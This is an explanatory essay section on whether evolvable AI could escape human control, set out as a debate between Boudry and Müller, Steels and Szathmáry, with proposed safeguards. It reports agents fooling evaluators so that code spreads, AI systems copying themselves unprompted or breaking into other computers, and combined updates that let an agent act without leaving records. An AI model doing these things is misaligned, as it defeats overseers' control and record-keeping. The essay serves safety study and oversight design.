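The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the warning about evolvable AI overstates how close we are to this danger. He argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that today's AI systems are domesticated, since people set the benchmarks and decide which systems to copy. Domestication can make animals very docile. Ecoffet and colleagues mention an experiment in which breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations.

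Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, also doubts that language models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if they fool predators, so the genes for them spread. A deployed language model doesn't spread further by misleading its user, and any apparent deception only imitates human behaviour.

This argument is stronger for deployed models than for evolutionary searches. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's score affects how many offspring it leaves, so code that fools the evaluator can spread for the same reason the moth's false eyes did. This feedback loop exists even though people own the computers and can stop the search.

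Another weakness of the animal comparison is that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make them better at escaping control, whereas breeders selected cattle for milk or meat, which does not help a cow escape a farmer's control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, and will miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing this, while a million uses after release would lead to about ten failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected on behaviour and appearance without understanding genetics, but accepts that this carries some risk.

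Müller and colleagues also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but say they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the most important safeguard, though they disagree about how soon it will be needed.

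### Safeguards and their cost

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control. The Living Library quotes their proposals to treat variants of a model as genetic material and to change selection pressures so that they work against deception.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn this into something an auditor could check. They would assess whether a system has:

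- the ability to create new instances of itself
- prompts, memories, code or other features that later versions inherit
- ways to vary those features, such as rewriting or merging
- selection pressure, for example from benchmarks or the market
- access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but a program outside the agents' control decides which of them reproduce. Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of each lineage, run agents in isolation, give each variant a revocable signature, and test whether it shuts down on command. They would also bar agents from obtaining cloud computers by themselves.

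Checking each update separately is not enough, because updates that pass review individually can be harmful together. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists the combined effect of several updates as an unsolved problem. For example, one update might shorten an agent's logs and another might let it edit more files. Together they would let the agent make changes that leave no record. The paper recommends independent checks on updates and a way to trace and undo harmful ones.

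Sheth and colleagues suggest monitoring a system as it runs, using monitors that need little compute and pass suspicious results to more capable ones. They would also limit how much each new product may differ from the last, so that human reviewers can keep up. Overseers could evolve alongside the system, but they would need something like the anchors that keep an evolving evaluator tied to human judgements. Sheth and colleagues propose these measures as research directions and do not test them.

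Limits also have drawbacks. Boudry objects that the precautionary principle gives too little weight to the benefits of the technology it restricts, and cites countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots although COVID itself caused far more clots. Sheth and colleagues say they do not want to restrict open-ended research broadly. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics, and accept that open-ended search can improve safety by finding weaknesses in other models.

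Human control over reproduction has probably done little to limit results so far. AlphaEvolve found its mathematical results and scheduling rule while people supplied the problems and the evaluators, and POET's walkers improved inside a simulator. Neither needed agents that could copy themselves onto other computers. Limits on novelty could hinder progress more, because they might rule out useful stepping stones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring this effect in harmless settings, for example by running a search for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall.
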